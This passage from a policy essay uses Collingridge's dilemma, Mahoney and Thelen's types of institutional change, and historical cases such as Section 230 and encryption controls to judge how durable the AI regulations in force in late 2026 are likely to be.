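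The technology also becomes harder to change. In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma of control. Early on, officials could control a technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are clear, but control has become "costly and slow" because people have built their work and habits around the technology. Facebook, for example, already had millions of users when researchers measured its effect on students' mental health.

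Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but ignore Collingridge's remedies. He wanted governments to keep several technical options open, favor technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, and prevent any one system from becoming too entrenched. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than Collingridge's version. Other scholars emphasize uncertainty, which waiting may not remove.

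The biologists at Asilomar started with strict precautions in 1975 and relaxed them later. This mostly worked, partly because few people outside laboratories depended on the research yet, and partly because the NIH could revise its guidelines without Congress. Starting with loose rules and tightening them later is harder, because by then the technology has customers.

### How rules change while staying in force

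American nuclear policy in the 1970s and European crop policy after mad cow disease both went through the sudden shifts that Baumgartner and Jones describe. These shifts changed how willingly officials gave permission, but not whether it was required. American reactors still need the licenses that Congress introduced in 1954, and a European directive had required approval for modified crops since 1990.

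Slower change is the subject of *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* by James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen (2010), who distinguish four types:

- In displacement, new rules replace the old ones.
- In layering, officials add new rules on top of the old ones or beside them.
- In drift, the rules stay the same but conditions change, so their effects change too.
- In conversion, people use the old rules for a new purpose.

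Mahoney and Thelen predict the type of institutional change from how easily a rule's defenders can block changes to it and how much leeway officials and judges have in interpreting or enforcing it.

| | Little room to interpret | Much room to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block change** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot block change** | Displacement | Conversion |

Biden's order ended by displacement. The next president could revoke it without anyone being able to stop him, and its reporting duty was too specific to reinterpret.

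Congress has dealt with online harm mainly by layering, which means adding new rules beside old ones. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for instance, added a duty beside Section 230. Even layering is slow when defenders of the existing rules have many chances to block it. The House passed its package of protections for children by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The Senate preferred its own bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed as a threat to speech and privacy (McKinney, 2026, *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote*). In October, Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to speed up that act's passage (Charles, 2026, *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation*).

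The 1992 sales-tax rule drifted, staying the same for 26 years while shopping moved online and Congress passed no law to update it. Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, argues that many basic American statutes have become nearly impossible to amend and that polarization is making this worse. If so, drift should become more common.

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 was conversion because it used rules about military intelligence to restrict a commercial chatbot. Section 230 fits the scheme less well. Its defenders in Congress could block change, which should have led to layering or drift, but judges converted the law within 21 months by reading it to cover distributors as well as publishers. Congress's ability to block bills didn't let it control the courts, and that ability later protected the judges' reading.

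### Which features go with a long life

The nuclear monopoly was set by statute and lasted eight years, while six later presidents have kept the Coordinated Framework on crops, which was only a White House policy. Biden's order does fit the expectation that statutes outlast executive orders, since a president can cancel an order alone. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, notes that scholars of presidents' power to make policy by order have largely overlooked how easily later administrations can change that policy. Presidents leave most of their predecessors' orders in place, and an order is most likely to be revoked when the other party wins the White House after campaigning against it.

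How long a stance lasts also depends on whether it leads to changes that are hard to reverse. The government could not easily have regained control of the internet's main lines after private carriers' lines replaced its own in 1995, or recalled encryption code that people had already copied abroad. A reporting duty is easier to undo because it creates no such changes.

In these cases, the size of the coalition behind a law is a poor guide to how long its stance lasted. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress is more likely to amend laws written by diverse coalitions than laws written by strong, unified ones. The EU's AI Act fits this finding, since rival governments and parties bargained over it for years and amended it after two years. But the House adopted the text that became Section 230 almost unanimously, under a Democratic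 president and a Republican Congress, and Congress did not narrow it by statute for 22 years.

How long a policy lasts seems to depend less on whether it has a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, than on who wants it renewed. Industry wanted the temporary ban on internet access taxes, which Congress made permanent, and the temporary nuclear liability cap of 1957, which Congress has extended into the 2060s. The two-year arrangement that tied 56-bit encryption exports to key recovery, which industry disliked, ended a few months early.

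The rules that lasted were most consistently those that some group depended on. American farmers built their planting around modified soybeans, and platforms built their businesses on Section 230. Intelligence agencies, though not an industry, relied on weak foreign encryption and defended export controls against nearly every computer company. No comparable group relied on Biden's order, and the scientists the NIH regulated wanted looser rules.

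Courts in the United States have mostly helped permissive rules. Judges interpreted Section 230 broadly and struck down the 1996 indecency law, and Bernstein's lawsuit put pressure on the encryption controls. Maltzman and Shipan found that judges' actions affect whether Congress amends a law. But courts can also weaken a permissive rule, as a 2024 ruling on TikTok's recommendations did.

Giving one body control over a policy does not reliably preserve a stance. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy controlled nuclear legislation when Congress ended the government monopoly, and the committee favored the change. European crop policy was decided in many venues, and it lasted because national governments disagreed about what should replace it. The number of people who can block a change seems to matter more than the number of committees that discuss it.

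### Do permissive stances last longer?

Four of the ten stances were mainly permissive: online liability, online commerce, American crops and Biden's order. One of those four has ended, compared with three of the six controlling stances. The sample is too small to show that permissive stances last longer. If the four that ended had been chosen at random, three or more would have been controlling about 45 percent of the time. This calculation also treats the cases as independent, which they are not, and ignores their ages. Two of the three surviving controlling stances are less than five years old.

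All four stances that ended were replaced by looser rules. Governments only partly tightened permissive stances, with laws on children's data and sex trafficking.

This pattern makes sense because companies burdened by a control know exactly what they would gain from repeal, while a permissive stance attracts customers and firms to the products it allows.

The pattern has exceptions, though. American drug regulation moved the other way in 1938, when Congress began requiring proof of safety before sale, and that requirement has lasted 88 years. Controls can gain supporters too, because drugmakers who have paid for trials have reason to want their rivals to pay as well.

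### The AI rules of December 2026

The following are inferences from ten cases and from theories that scholars developed mostly for other subjects.

In the United States, Trump's testing program and the accord of September 29 are at least as easy to reverse as Biden's order was. Neither is a statute, so the next president could drop both in January 2029. The absence of a federal license for AI models will probably last much longer, because requiring one would take a law that the Democrats cannot pass alone, even after they take control of Congress in January 2027. The most likely change is therefore layering, perhaps through an audit requirement that leaves companies free to release models without approval. A serious accident could change this quickly, but the incidents of July 2026 did not.

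California's and New York's laws are statutes, and companies are learning to comply with them, so the laws gain support each year against attempts by Congress to override them. They are most vulnerable now, while they are new and New York's has yet to take effect.

The EU's AI Act is new enough to be at high risk of being changed, especially its most demanding part, the rules for listed high-risk uses. Those rules will not apply until December 2027, so few certifiers or compliant companies have a stake in them yet, and legislators could delay them again before then with little opposition. Once firms have paid to comply, they will have a reason to oppose exemptions for competitors. Full repeal is unlikely, because the Commission wants one set of rules for the single market and the 1990 crop directive survived far worse disputes.

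China has the fewest people able to block a change, so its leaders can replace technical requirements quickly, as they did in 2023 when they softened their draft generative AI rules within three months. The duty to control political content is likely to last longest, since it predates AI and the Communist Party depends on it.

Any law that identifies powerful models by a fixed amount of computing can become more permissive without a vote to change it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, some will fall below the threshold. The European Commission can adjust its threshold of 10^25 operations without a new act of Parliament, which should reduce the problem if it does so in time.
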